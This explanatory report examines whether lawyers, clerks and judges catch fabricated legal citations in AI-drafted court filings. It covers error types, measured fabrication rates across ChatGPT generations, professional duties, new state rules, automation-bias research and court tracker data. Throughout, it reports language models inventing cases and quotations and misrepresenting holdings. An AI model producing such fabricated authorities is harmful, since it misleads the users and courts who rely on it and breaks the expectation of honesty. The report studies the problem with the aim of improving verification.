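# Do experts catch fabricated legal citations in AI-written documents?

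## What a fabricated legal citation is and how one is checked

A legal citation is a short reference to the court decision, statute or other source that supports a statement about the law. Lawyers call such a source an authority. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write citations fluently, but some of them are fabricated. A fabricated citation either refers to a case that does not exist or combines the name of one case with the reference for another. Models can also produce misrepresented authorities, which are real sources cited for statements they do not support.

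The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. In 2023, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited six judicial opinions ChatGPT had invented, including quotations. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the cases, the passenger's lawyers vouched for them in affidavits, and the judge sanctioned the lawyers for bad faith. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) puts the number of court filings with such citations at more than 1,000.

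Courts and bar associations have responded mainly by insisting on cite-checking, in which someone looks up each authority and compares it with what the document says about it. The work and skill this takes depend on what is wrong with the citation.

### The parts of a citation

Citations in US court filings follow the Bluebook, a manual that fixes their form. Liu and colleagues take this one apart:

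*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)

*Aves v. Shah* names the parties, and the numbers and abbreviation that follow show where to find the opinion. Court opinions are published in series of volumes called reporters, and "F.2d" stands for the second series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts. This opinion begins on page 762 of volume 997. The second page number, 767, is the pincite, the exact page that supports the lawyer's point. The brackets give the court (the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit) and the year of the decision. Many opinions are never printed in a reporter, and lawyers cite those by a database number such as 2019 WL 1396975. "WL" stands for Westlaw, a subscription research service.

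A citation can be checked because all these parts have to agree with one another. A reader can learn very little from its appearance, since the form is regular and a language model reproduces it easily. One of the invented cases in the *Mata* brief, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), has every part of the citation in its place.

Courts depend on citations because much of American law consists of earlier decisions. A lawyer who argues that a deadline can be extended needs a decision in which a court said so. The judge has no time to redo both sides' research, and so trusts that the cited decision exists and supports the point. Courts have called fabricating citations "an abuse of the adversary system". They also care about the pincite, since opinions can run to dozens of pages. In 2024 an Ohio federal court warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations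 without one.

### Five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues defined five types of citation error, based on errors in real filings. Four of the examples below come from court documents. The researchers wrote the wrong-pincite example for LePhantomCite, their test set for software that checks citations.

| Error | Example | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-existent citation | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", from a self-represented plaintiff in Nevada. There is no such case. | Look up the reference in a case-law database. |
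| Mismatched name | *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, 2019 WL 1396975, from a lawyer in Pennsylvania. The number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | Look up the reference and compare name, court and year. |
| Wrong pincite | "830 F.3d at 511" for a passage on page 514. | Open a copy of the opinion that shows the reporter's page numbers and turn to the page. |
| Misquotation | A sentence on courts' power to "police themselves", in quotation marks and credited to *Chambers v. NASCO*. The decision does not contain it. | Search the opinion for the exact words. |
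| Misrepresented content | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for what a plaintiff must show about the content and origin of a defamatory statement. The opinion does not deal with that. | Read the opinion and judge whether it supports the claim. |

A non-existent citation and a mismatched name are both fabricated citations, and a database lookup exposes either one in moments. A lookup won't catch a wrong pincite, a misquotation or misrepresented content, because the case is real. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson write in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, their summary for general readers, that checking for those three errors requires access to the opinion itself.

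A failed search for a citation can have innocent explanations. To build their test set, Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs of 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had chatbots to draft with. They could not find 2,854 of them, about one in ten, on CourtListener, a large free database of US opinions. Most of those were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which CourtListener cannot resolve. Typing errors can also make a search fail. One brief gave "216 F.3d 659" for a case at 276 F.3d 659, so anyone who looked up the printed number would not have found the case. Before calling a citation fabricated, a careful checker also searches by party name and tries a second database.

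The second database usually costs money. Commercial providers can bill up to $100 per query, and most people who argue their own cases (pro se litigants) have no subscription. Pincites are even harder to check, because for many opinions only Westlaw and LexisNexis carry the official page numbers. Checking is easier in Canada, where a free non-profit database, CanLII, covers every jurisdiction. A tribunal there could remark that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", but no American judge can assume a simple search is enough.

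Misquotation seems the easiest error to catch, since a checker can search the opinion for the quoted words, but human lawyers misquote too. A pre-chatbot brief in *Loveridge v. Hall* had "jurisdiction over all" where the source has "jurisdiction of all". A slip like that changes nothing, so a checker has to decide whether it is worth raising. Misrepresented content calls for much more judgement, because lawyers routinely stretch decisions as far as they can and the line between a bold reading and a false one is blurry, though probably less so than one might fear. When a second, senior expert on the research team reviewed 40 of the altered holdings in the test set, the two reviewers agreed on 95% and considered the rest borderline. Those holdings were altered on purpose, however, and misrepresentations in real briefs would presumably be harder to judge.

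Another fault, outside the five types, is to cite a real decision and describe it accurately when it is no longer law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI research tools for lawyers, gives the example of a tool that answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard of *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. To catch this fault, a checker needs a record of how later courts treated the decision, which CourtListener does not have.

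### How often models fabricate citations

The best measurement over time comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, from the first GPT-3.5 model to GPT-5.1. They wrote the prompts by taking filings that contained fabricated citations and inferring the kind of request that would have produced them. One prompt asks for an objection, with relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff be required to pay court fees. The models returned more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them against CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no real case matched it or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

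The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

Small percentages per citation add up over a document. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and each is fabricated independently of the others. At 1.23%, about 22% of such briefs would contain at least one fabricated citation; at 6.57%, about 74% would. Fabrications probably cluster in practice, which would lower both figures, but a lawyer who spot-checks three citations out of 20 is clearly taking a risk at either rate. Newer models also put more citations into each document. And they draw on less famous cases: half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, whereas for GPT-4o the median fell as low as 105. A reader is less likely to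 know such a case from memory. (Obscurity can't be the whole reason for the later rise in fabrication, since GPT-4o had both the most obscure cases and the lowest rate.)

These numbers may not match AI's general error rate in legal work. All eight models were the free-tier default of their time, so the numbers reflect what a self-represented litigant or a lawyer in a hurry would have got from the browser. A paid model may do better. All the prompts were based on filings that went wrong, which may make them harder than average. However, the count leaves out misquotations and misrepresented authorities, and including them could raise the rate.

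The newest model in the test dates from late 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the count on the models of late 2026. The closest evidence is a multiple-choice test in Demir (2026), *Commit or Abstain?*, which gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (a holding is the legal point a court decided) the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had swapped the right holding for a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the correct answer. At their lowest reasoning settings, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong holding in 38% of those questions, GPT-6 Luna in 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%. These are not fabrication rates, because every option was a real holding. They measure how often a model picks an answer when none of the holdings offered is right, which is closer to the source of misrepresented authority.

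Vendors of legal software have long argued that their products avoid the problem because the software retrieves real documents and has the model write from them (retrieval-augmented generation). Magesh and colleagues tested this claim in 2024 with more than 200 legal questions. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of them. These rates are not comparable to fabrication rates, though they are often cited beside them, because they count whole answers rather than single citations. An answer failed if it contained any incorrect information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. Much of what the researchers caught was therefore misrepresentation of real sources, which a quick lookup does not reveal.

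Those products have changed since 2024, and there seems to be no comparable measurement of the current versions. There is evidence that people still get into trouble with them. Demir cites a federal case from October 2026 in which someone who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Who checks, and what duty each person bears

A citation in a brief can get past five people with very unequal duties before it does harm: the drafter, the lawyer who signs, the opposing lawyer, the judge's law clerk and the judge.

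The drafter may be a junior lawyer, a paralegal or the client. Junior lawyers have their own duties of competence and diligence under Rules 1.1 and 1.3 of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, the American Bar Association's template for state ethics rules. The supervising lawyer is largely accountable for a paralegal's mistakes, since Rules 5.1 and 5.3 make senior lawyers responsible for seeing that subordinates and assistants meet professional standards. Restrepo and colleagues mention a Massachusetts lawyer who tried to blame "interns" for fictitious citations, and treat this as a failure of supervision.

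A lawyer's legal responsibility for a citation comes mainly from signing the filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports it. Rule 3.3 of the Model Rules separately forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court. Because that rule requires knowledge, Restrepo and colleagues treat filing a fabricated citation without noticing as a failure of competence and diligence. They consider it a breach of candor if the lawyer learns, or has strong reason to suspect, that the case is false and still relies on it, as happened in *Mata*. Sanctions are not automatic. In *United States v. Cohen*, the court declined to impose them because nobody had established bad faith.

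A pro se litigant drafts and signs their own filings, usually has no legal training, and often doesn't know that a chatbot can make up a case.

Opposing lawyers check the other side's brief, though they don't certify it, because they owe competent work to their own client, who benefits if the other side's authorities prove invalid. These checks sometimes work. In the Texas Court of Appeals case *Rochon Eidsvig Rochon Hafer v. JGB Collateral* (2025), the opposing side wrote in its brief that it could not find four of the cited cases. The lawyer who had cited them did not explain or correct the citations after this warning, and the court could not find the cases either. The judges found breaches of both competence and candor, though they accepted that the lawyer had not meant to deceive anyone.

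Law clerks, often recent graduates, read the filings for the judge and verify the arguments. They answer to the judge and don't certify anything to the parties. The judge has to apply the law correctly, whatever the parties filed, and is the last person who can stop a fabricated citation from entering a ruling. Since September 2025, California has required its courts to have policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output.

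Checking a citation falls first to the people with the clearest duty to do it. When they skip the check, the work is left to people who have less reason to expect it. Liu and colleagues document a string of 2025 decisions in which courts say that opposing lawyers, clerks and judges are badly placed to do this work. The lawyers who skipped the check often plead lack of time.

### Rules written with AI in mind

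The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI without adding new ones. Lawyers should understand what a tool can and cannot do before they use it for a client, and they remain responsible for confidentiality, supervision and billing when they do. Several states issued similar guidance. Restrepo and colleagues argue that the ABA opinion's main effect was to weaken the excuse that a lawyer did not know a chatbot could invent a case.

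States have since begun to write verification into binding rules, and California has gone furthest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 at the end of September 2026. The Governor of California's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes the law as a ban on handing core legal work over to AI entirely. From 1 January 2027, a narrower provision bars lawyers in the state from filing a paper that contains citations they have not personally verified, according to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight, quoted in the same article, points out that the duty covers every citation, including one from a paralegal, a research service or an old brief. A partner who signs a filing would apparently have to recheck citations that an associate has already checked.

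Separately, the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to the state's rule on candor. It would require lawyers to make sure before filing that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context", which covers misrepresented authority as well as invented cases. The second round of public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and in October Demir still listed the amendments as not adopted.

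Texas would make the change through court procedure. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), an order of 26 June, proposes that anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, represents that they verified its accuracy, "including that the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The promise about citations is unqualified, whereas the signer vouches that the filing is not groundless only "to the best of the signer's knowledge", after reasonable inquiry. The judges added a comment that the rule is not meant for disputes over how to interpret a real authority, so it excludes much of the grey area around misrepresentation. They expected the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026, but the court's list of orders (Supreme Court of Texas, 2026) shows no final approval up to 22 September, and Demir was still calling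 it a proposal in October.

Other courts already have similar rules. Florida's Supreme Court had issued one by early June (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*), and a lawyer's signature there now amounts to a statement that the lawyer verified the authorities (State Bar of Wisconsin, *Ethics Watch*). Connecticut's judges require lawyers and people representing themselves to independently verify every AI-generated citation, and threaten sanctions that can end a case (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). In November 2026, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which decided *Aves v. Shah*, required human review of every filing that uses AI. Henderson (2026) calls this step unprecedented in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*.

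## Why a reviewer can miss a fabricated citation

A reviewer who misses a fabricated citation has either never looked the case up, or looked it up and misjudged the result. A catch requires both steps to go right, so its probability is a product:

chance of a catch = chance of looking × chance of judging correctly after looking

Suppose a lawyer looks up 60% of the citations in a brief and recognises 98% of the non-existent cases among them. That lawyer catches about 59% of all the non-existent cases. Perfect judgement would raise this only to 60%, whereas looking up 90% of the citations would raise it to 88%. Judgement matters more when a case is real but the brief misdescribes its holding. If the same lawyer notices 70% of the misdescribed holdings in the opinions they open, they catch 42% of them overall, and improving their judgement to 90% would raise that to 54%. A reviewer like this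 misses invented cases mainly by not looking them up, but can miss misdescribed holdings either by not opening the opinion or by misjudging what it says.

Judging correctly includes comparing the names, because the reference in a mismatched citation leads to a real case.

### What expertise adds

Legal expertise mainly helps a reviewer judge an opinion after opening it. An experienced lawyer can tell a holding from a passing remark, notice that a quoted sentence comes from the dissent, and see when a brief reads a decision too broadly. But the reviewer has to decide whether to open the opinion based only on the citation and the sentence it supports.

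A citation contains little for an expert to recognise. Every part of a fabricated citation like *Varghese* looks normal, and lawyers are used to seeing unfamiliar case names in briefs because none of them knows more than a small fraction of American case law. The sentence beside the citation may even be correct, because a model can state a real rule and invent the case that supports it. A reader who knows the rule well may then have less reason to check the citation than a novice would.

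Expertise can help at this stage too. A specialist in a narrow field may be suspicious of an unfamiliar decision that settles the point perfectly, and someone who uses case reporters daily may notice a volume number too high for the year. But these doubts help only if the reviewer then looks up the citation, and a well-made fabrication may not raise any.

Ordinary users seem to spot hallucinations by cues that a fabricated citation lacks. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of those who had knowingly encountered a hallucination, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. The survey couldn't capture hallucinations that people never noticed, which presumably include the well-written ones.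 Ryser and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments in which people tended to trust answers that came with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, though trust typically fell when people checked the references and found them wrong. So a citation can make a reader less inclined to check whether it is real.

### What a second reviewer adds

The value of each extra person who reads a brief depends heavily on whether that person checks it independently of the others. Lawyers and courts often take comfort in the number of readers.

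At GPT-5.1's fabrication rate of 6.57%, the earlier brief with 20 citations had about a 74% chance of containing at least one fake. If a reviewer independently catches 90% of fakes, the rate per citation drops to 0.657%, and the chance that the brief still contains a fake drops to 1 − (1 − 0.00657)²⁰, or about 12%. A second independent reviewer with the same catch rate lowers that chance to about 1.3%.

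A fabricated citation can get past two reviewers. The second may look up only a few citations, knowing there is another reviewer, or both may check less carefully because each is counting on the other.

| Who checks | Fakes that survive | Chance of at least one fake in the brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 100% | 74% |
| One reviewer who catches 90% | 10% | 12% |
| Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% | 1% | 1.3% |
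| One who catches 90%, then one who catches 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Two who each catch 50% | 25% | 28% |

In the fourth row, the second reviewer adds almost nothing. In the last row, the pair does worse than a single careful reviewer. Under these assumptions, two reviewers who rely on each other must each catch more than about 68% of fakes for the pair to do better than one reviewer who catches 90%.

Two reviewers can also miss the same fake citation even when neither relies on the other. If both look up the cases that carry the main argument and skip the supporting citations in a footnote, both will miss a fake in the footnote, and so will any additional reviewer who works this way. The 1.3% figure holds only if the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, and people with the same training and the same deadline probably miss many of the same things.

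Fabricated citations are easier to catch when a brief contains several, because a reviewer who finds one will usually check the rest. The *Mata* brief had six. A reviewer who had a 50% chance of checking each citation would have missed all six only once in 64 tries. A single fake among 19 sound citations is harder to catch, and the same reviewer would miss it half the time.

Everyone who reads a filing, from drafter to judge, has some reason to think that someone else has checked the citations. The signing lawyer has an associate, the opposing lawyer knows that the signer has certified the filing, and the clerk may expect the opposing lawyer to have complained about anything false. California's rule that lawyers must personally verify each citation addresses this problem, though it can mean repeating an associate's work.

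### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss problems it doesn't flag, when other information should have led to a different judgement. It can cause an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, for instance by pasting an invented case into a brief. It can also cause an error of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. A lawyer who runs a brief through citation-checking software and never opens the citations it passed risks an error of omission.

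*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* examined software that warns clinicians about dangerous prescriptions. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software raised no alert, and they acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. Complex tasks and interruptions had no effect on the bias, although the experimenters had expected them to make it worse.

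In their classic review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) give attention the central role. People become complacent, meaning they monitor a machine too little, when other tasks compete for their attention, as they might in a law office before a deadline. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts and novices, and in teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

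Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, are more hopeful. In a review focused mostly on health care, they screened 13,821 papers and kept 74. Workload, time pressure, trust in the system and experience with the task all affected the bias. They list measures that might reduce it, including training users and reminding them that they are accountable. The two reviews don't necessarily conflict, since a measure can reduce a bias without preventing it, but a reviewer whose bias is only reduced can still miss many fabricated citations.

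Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that the bias persists with newer AI tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. So a percentage from medicine or aviation may not apply to law.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience considerably reduced errors when radiologists were given wrong suggestions, but the most experienced still got more than half of those cases wrong. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced groups rated 79.7%, 81.3% and 82.3%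 of the mammograms correctly. With wrong ones, the figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%.

The radiologists had the image in front of them, so they could apply their expertise without first deciding to look up the evidence. A lawyer reading a brief has the AI's answer but not the court opinion. These numbers therefore apply to how well reviewers judge evidence once they have it, and even very experienced lawyers would get no comparable benefit from their experience until they opened the case.

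High stakes don't seem to stop people from deferring to a machine either. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes simulated drone missions in which participants classified images as civilians or enemy combatants and decided whether to fire. A robot then randomly agreed or disagreed with each classification. Participants were mostly accurate at first, but they changed their answer in most cases where the robot disagreed. Unlike lawyers, however, they had no way to check the robot's claim.

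Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that this is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and object that requiring awareness does too little to address the design and working conditions that contribute to it. A lawyer who is fully aware of the bias may still have too little time to check 20 citations before a deadline. Lawyers can also become less careful about checking as they keep using AI, which the legal scholar Armin Alimardani calls verification drift.

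Automation bias can explain a reviewer's errors only if the reviewer knows that a machine was involved. An opposing lawyer or a law clerk usually reads a brief signed by a person and may not know that a chatbot wrote part of it. If they fail to check the citations, they are trusting the lawyer who signed it. So it matters whether people defer to machines more than they defer to each other.

### Advice that was right half the time

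Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested this at Lancaster University in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. They recruited 295 people online and asked each to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Half of the faces were real. Each face appeared beside a prediction, which one group believed came from an AI and the other from humans. The researchers made up the predictions so that exactly half were right. They chose faces that were difficult but manageable. In an earlier study, people without advice had classified each one correctly 64% to 84% of the time.

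The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference. The AI group agreed with it on an average of 48.4 of the 80 faces and was 66% accurate, while the human group agreed on 46.9 and was 67% accurate. Across both groups, participants agreed with an average of 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones.

This gap does not seem to show that people used the advice strategically, following it when it was useful and disregarding it when it was not, as Pearson and colleagues conclude. In their paper, people without advice were 67% accurate. Someone who ignored the predictions and judged at that level would still agree with about 27 of the 40 correct ones and 13 of the 40 wrong ones. Compared with this baseline, correct advice raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about ten. The comparison is rough, since the baseline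 comes from different participants, but it looks as if people gave good and bad advice similar weight and the effects cancelled out.

In the study's most quoted result, participants with less negative views of AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. The effect appeared among those who thought the advice came from an AI but not among those who thought it came from humans. Sophie Nightingale, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that AI guidance "has a quite specific ability to engender biases". The evidence for that is fairly thin. Only one of the two attitude scales showed the effect, and a significant result in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ.

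The lack of a difference between AI and human advice may matter more for citations. If people rely on a human's word about as much as on a machine's, clerks and opposing lawyers are not safer reviewers just because they haven't seen the chatbot. The experiment differed greatly from legal work, though. The participants were not experts, were paid £5 whatever they answered, and had no database in which to look up a face.

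Participants who reported that they always used the advice had agreed with it on only 49.7 of the 80 faces. People may not be good at remembering how much they relied on advice, so lawyers' accounts of their own checking may also be unreliable.

### When fakes are rare

Even a reviewer with no special trust in machines can miss a fabricated citation, because most citations are sound. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

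Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner brought the low-prevalence effect into research on visual search in 2005. In a typical visual search experiment, a person looks at a series of cluttered displays and reports whether a target is present. Most earlier experiments had put a target in half or all of the displays. Wolfe's team made targets rare and found that misses rose steeply, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes this work and reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of displays or fewer.

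The effect appears even when people can search for as long as they like. The usual explanation is that they adjust to how rarely targets appear, becoming less willing to call an ambiguous item a target and giving up the search sooner. Haste may cause some of the misses, since people can catch their own mistakes when they are allowed to correct their last answer.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect in experts at work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital, slowly enough to keep the prevalence of cancer at around 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were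 found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven were certainly visible.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would work against the result. That is plausible, but people may also try harder when they know they are being tested.

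Nobody seems to have tested the low-prevalence effect on legal citations. The fabrication rates measured for chatbots, between 1.23% and about 25% per citation, mostly fall in the range where the effect appears in the laboratory, and the rate across all citations that a clerk reads must be far lower. But the laboratory task is scanning a picture, which differs from deciding whether to look up a case. If the effect carries over, it would probably mainly make clerks less likely to look cases up. A clerk who has looked up hundreds of citations and found them all real can reasonably conclude that checking isn't worth the effort.

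Better models would then make reviewers miss a larger share of fabricated citations, but briefs could still end up with fewer of them. If the fabrication rate fell from 6.57% to 1.23% and the share of fakes that reviewers miss rose in response from 10% to 30%, the number of fakes left after review would drop from about 6.6 to 3.7 per 1,000 citations. Reviewers would have to miss more than half of all fakes to cancel out the model's improvement.

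Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes to the search task to reduce misses, including slower responses and two people searching together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that this also raised false alarms. That searching in pairs didn't help is another reason to doubt the 1.3% in the table above. For law firms, the equivalent of the bursts would be planting fake citations in drafts and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

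### Are existence checks too cheap to skip?

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that the psychology of difficult judgements, such as reading an ambiguous mammogram, explains why reviewers miss invented cases. A case is either in the database or not, and finding out usually takes moments.

This is largely right about the judging step. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no low-prevalence effect among experts or novices searching for lesions, and suggests that the task may have been too easy to produce one. Checking whether a case exists is easier still. There are exceptions, such as a real case missing from a free database, but a lawyer who searches Westlaw for a fabricated case will nearly always find that it isn't there.

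A reviewer can miss a fabricated citation because, although looking one up is quick, the reviewer has to decide to do it again and again, and most lookups find nothing wrong. At a fabrication rate of 1.23%, a lawyer has to look up about 81 citations on average to find one fake. More than half the time, the first 50 lookups will turn up no fakes. At three minutes each, 20 lookups take an hour, which may be the time the lawyer was trying to save by using the chatbot.

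A little extra effort does seem to deter people from correcting machines. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Surveys of general users also suggest that many don't check AI output. Ryser and colleagues cite one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on the output of language models without verifying it, and another by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content. These are self-reports from people in all sorts of jobs, most of whom owe no duty to a court, so the share among lawyers could be very different.

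Some lawyers skip the check even after a direct warning. In April 2026, Alabama's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs cited numerous non-existent cases. According to Scientific American, the lawyer had learned that one filing contained a made-up precedent and promised that it wouldn't happen again, then cited more non-existent cases at the end of the next sentence. He knew that the tool could invent cases and knew the possible consequences, but still didn't do a quick lookup. The reason may have been workload or indifference rather than trust in the software, and we can't tell from one case how common this is.

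Being able to look up citations easily helps most when a reviewer routinely checks every one, because the reviewer then can't misjudge which ones to check. A firm could have a paralegal attach a copy of each cited opinion to every draft. The partner who signs would still have to open the copies rather than assume the paralegal had read them.

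## Court records: fabricated citations in filings and who found them

Court decisions are the best record of fabricated citations that got past the lawyer who signed the filing, though they cover only those that someone later noticed. They often show who noticed the mistake and how the lawyer explained it.

### How the lists are built

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of such decisions. He started it in April 2025, when he was teaching a class on the limits of language models and realised how little data there was on hallucinations in law. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and that he had 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

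Each entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a decision by a court or tribunal. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and if it discussed the use of AI more than in passing. An opponent's accusation doesn't count if the court doesn't address it. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. Most entries involve invented cases, but false quotations and misrepresented authorities also count.

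Often nobody has established that AI wrote the fake citation. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October 2026 and found 587 US entries involving lawyers. The field for the AI tool was marked "Implied" in 321 of them and "Unidentified" in another 145. Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief in a criminal appeal it decided on 4 December 2026. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain where the cases came from, but she denied that generative AI had written that part. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, listed the appeal as a generative AI incident despite her denial.

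The uncertainty about who or what invented the two cases matters for research on AI, but much less for research on checking, because the Nebraska lawyer did not catch them either way. People also made up citations before chatbots existed. Liu and colleagues point to a federal case in Puerto Rico that dealt with a made-up citation in 2009, though they consider such cases rare.

The Princeton compilation, by the same researchers, counts more than 1,000 court filings. They merged their own finds with Charlotin's data, so their total does not independently confirm his.

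### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted in Charlotin's list, 885 (59%) involved pro se litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The split was almost the same a year earlier, when the list was much shorter. The October 2025 download used in Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* contained 160 US cases with pro se litigants and 114 with lawyers.

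The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a smaller list for the United Kingdom, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classes 64% of them as involving people representing themselves and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that these figures describe his collection and do not measure how often either group makes mistakes.

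The same warning applies to the most repeated finding about lawyers. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in the 114 lawyer cases were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. This doesn't show that small firms are more prone to filing fabricated citations, because they make up much of the American legal profession and nobody has counted how many AI-assisted briefs they file. Large firms may also have more people to catch a fake before filing, or more money to settle the matter quietly afterwards.

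### Has the growth stopped?

In May 2026, Charlotin told Scientific American that his list had stopped growing exponentially and that its growth had levelled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Robert reports that by late November the list had 462 decisions for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth.

The latest quarters always look too low because older decisions keep turning up, so this decline may be less steep than it looks. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the list at about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the four quarters of 2026 from November's total leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, a third more than the list held at the time. The third quarter of 2026 would match the second with only 59 late additions. So the rapid growth has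 ended and a real decline is plausible, but its size won't be clear until well into 2027.

Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. That may be right, although fabrication rose again in the newest model that Liu and colleagues tested. Decisions also come months after the filings they concern, so those from late 2026 partly reflect what people were using in 2025. The list would also shrink if opposing lawyers settled more of these incidents privately, judges grew tired of writing about them, or readers noticed fewer fakes. The list doesn't contain the information needed to tell these explanations apart.

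US lawyers didn't seem to have become more careful by autumn 2026. Vaquill counted 4 entries involving them for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October.

### *Mata v. Avianca*: the opponent looked

In *Mata*, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief asking the court not to dismiss the injury claim. One of them researched the brief with ChatGPT because the firm's legal research subscription gave him little access to federal cases, and a colleague signed it. The airline's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cited decisions. Judge P. Kevin Castel could not find them either and ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies.

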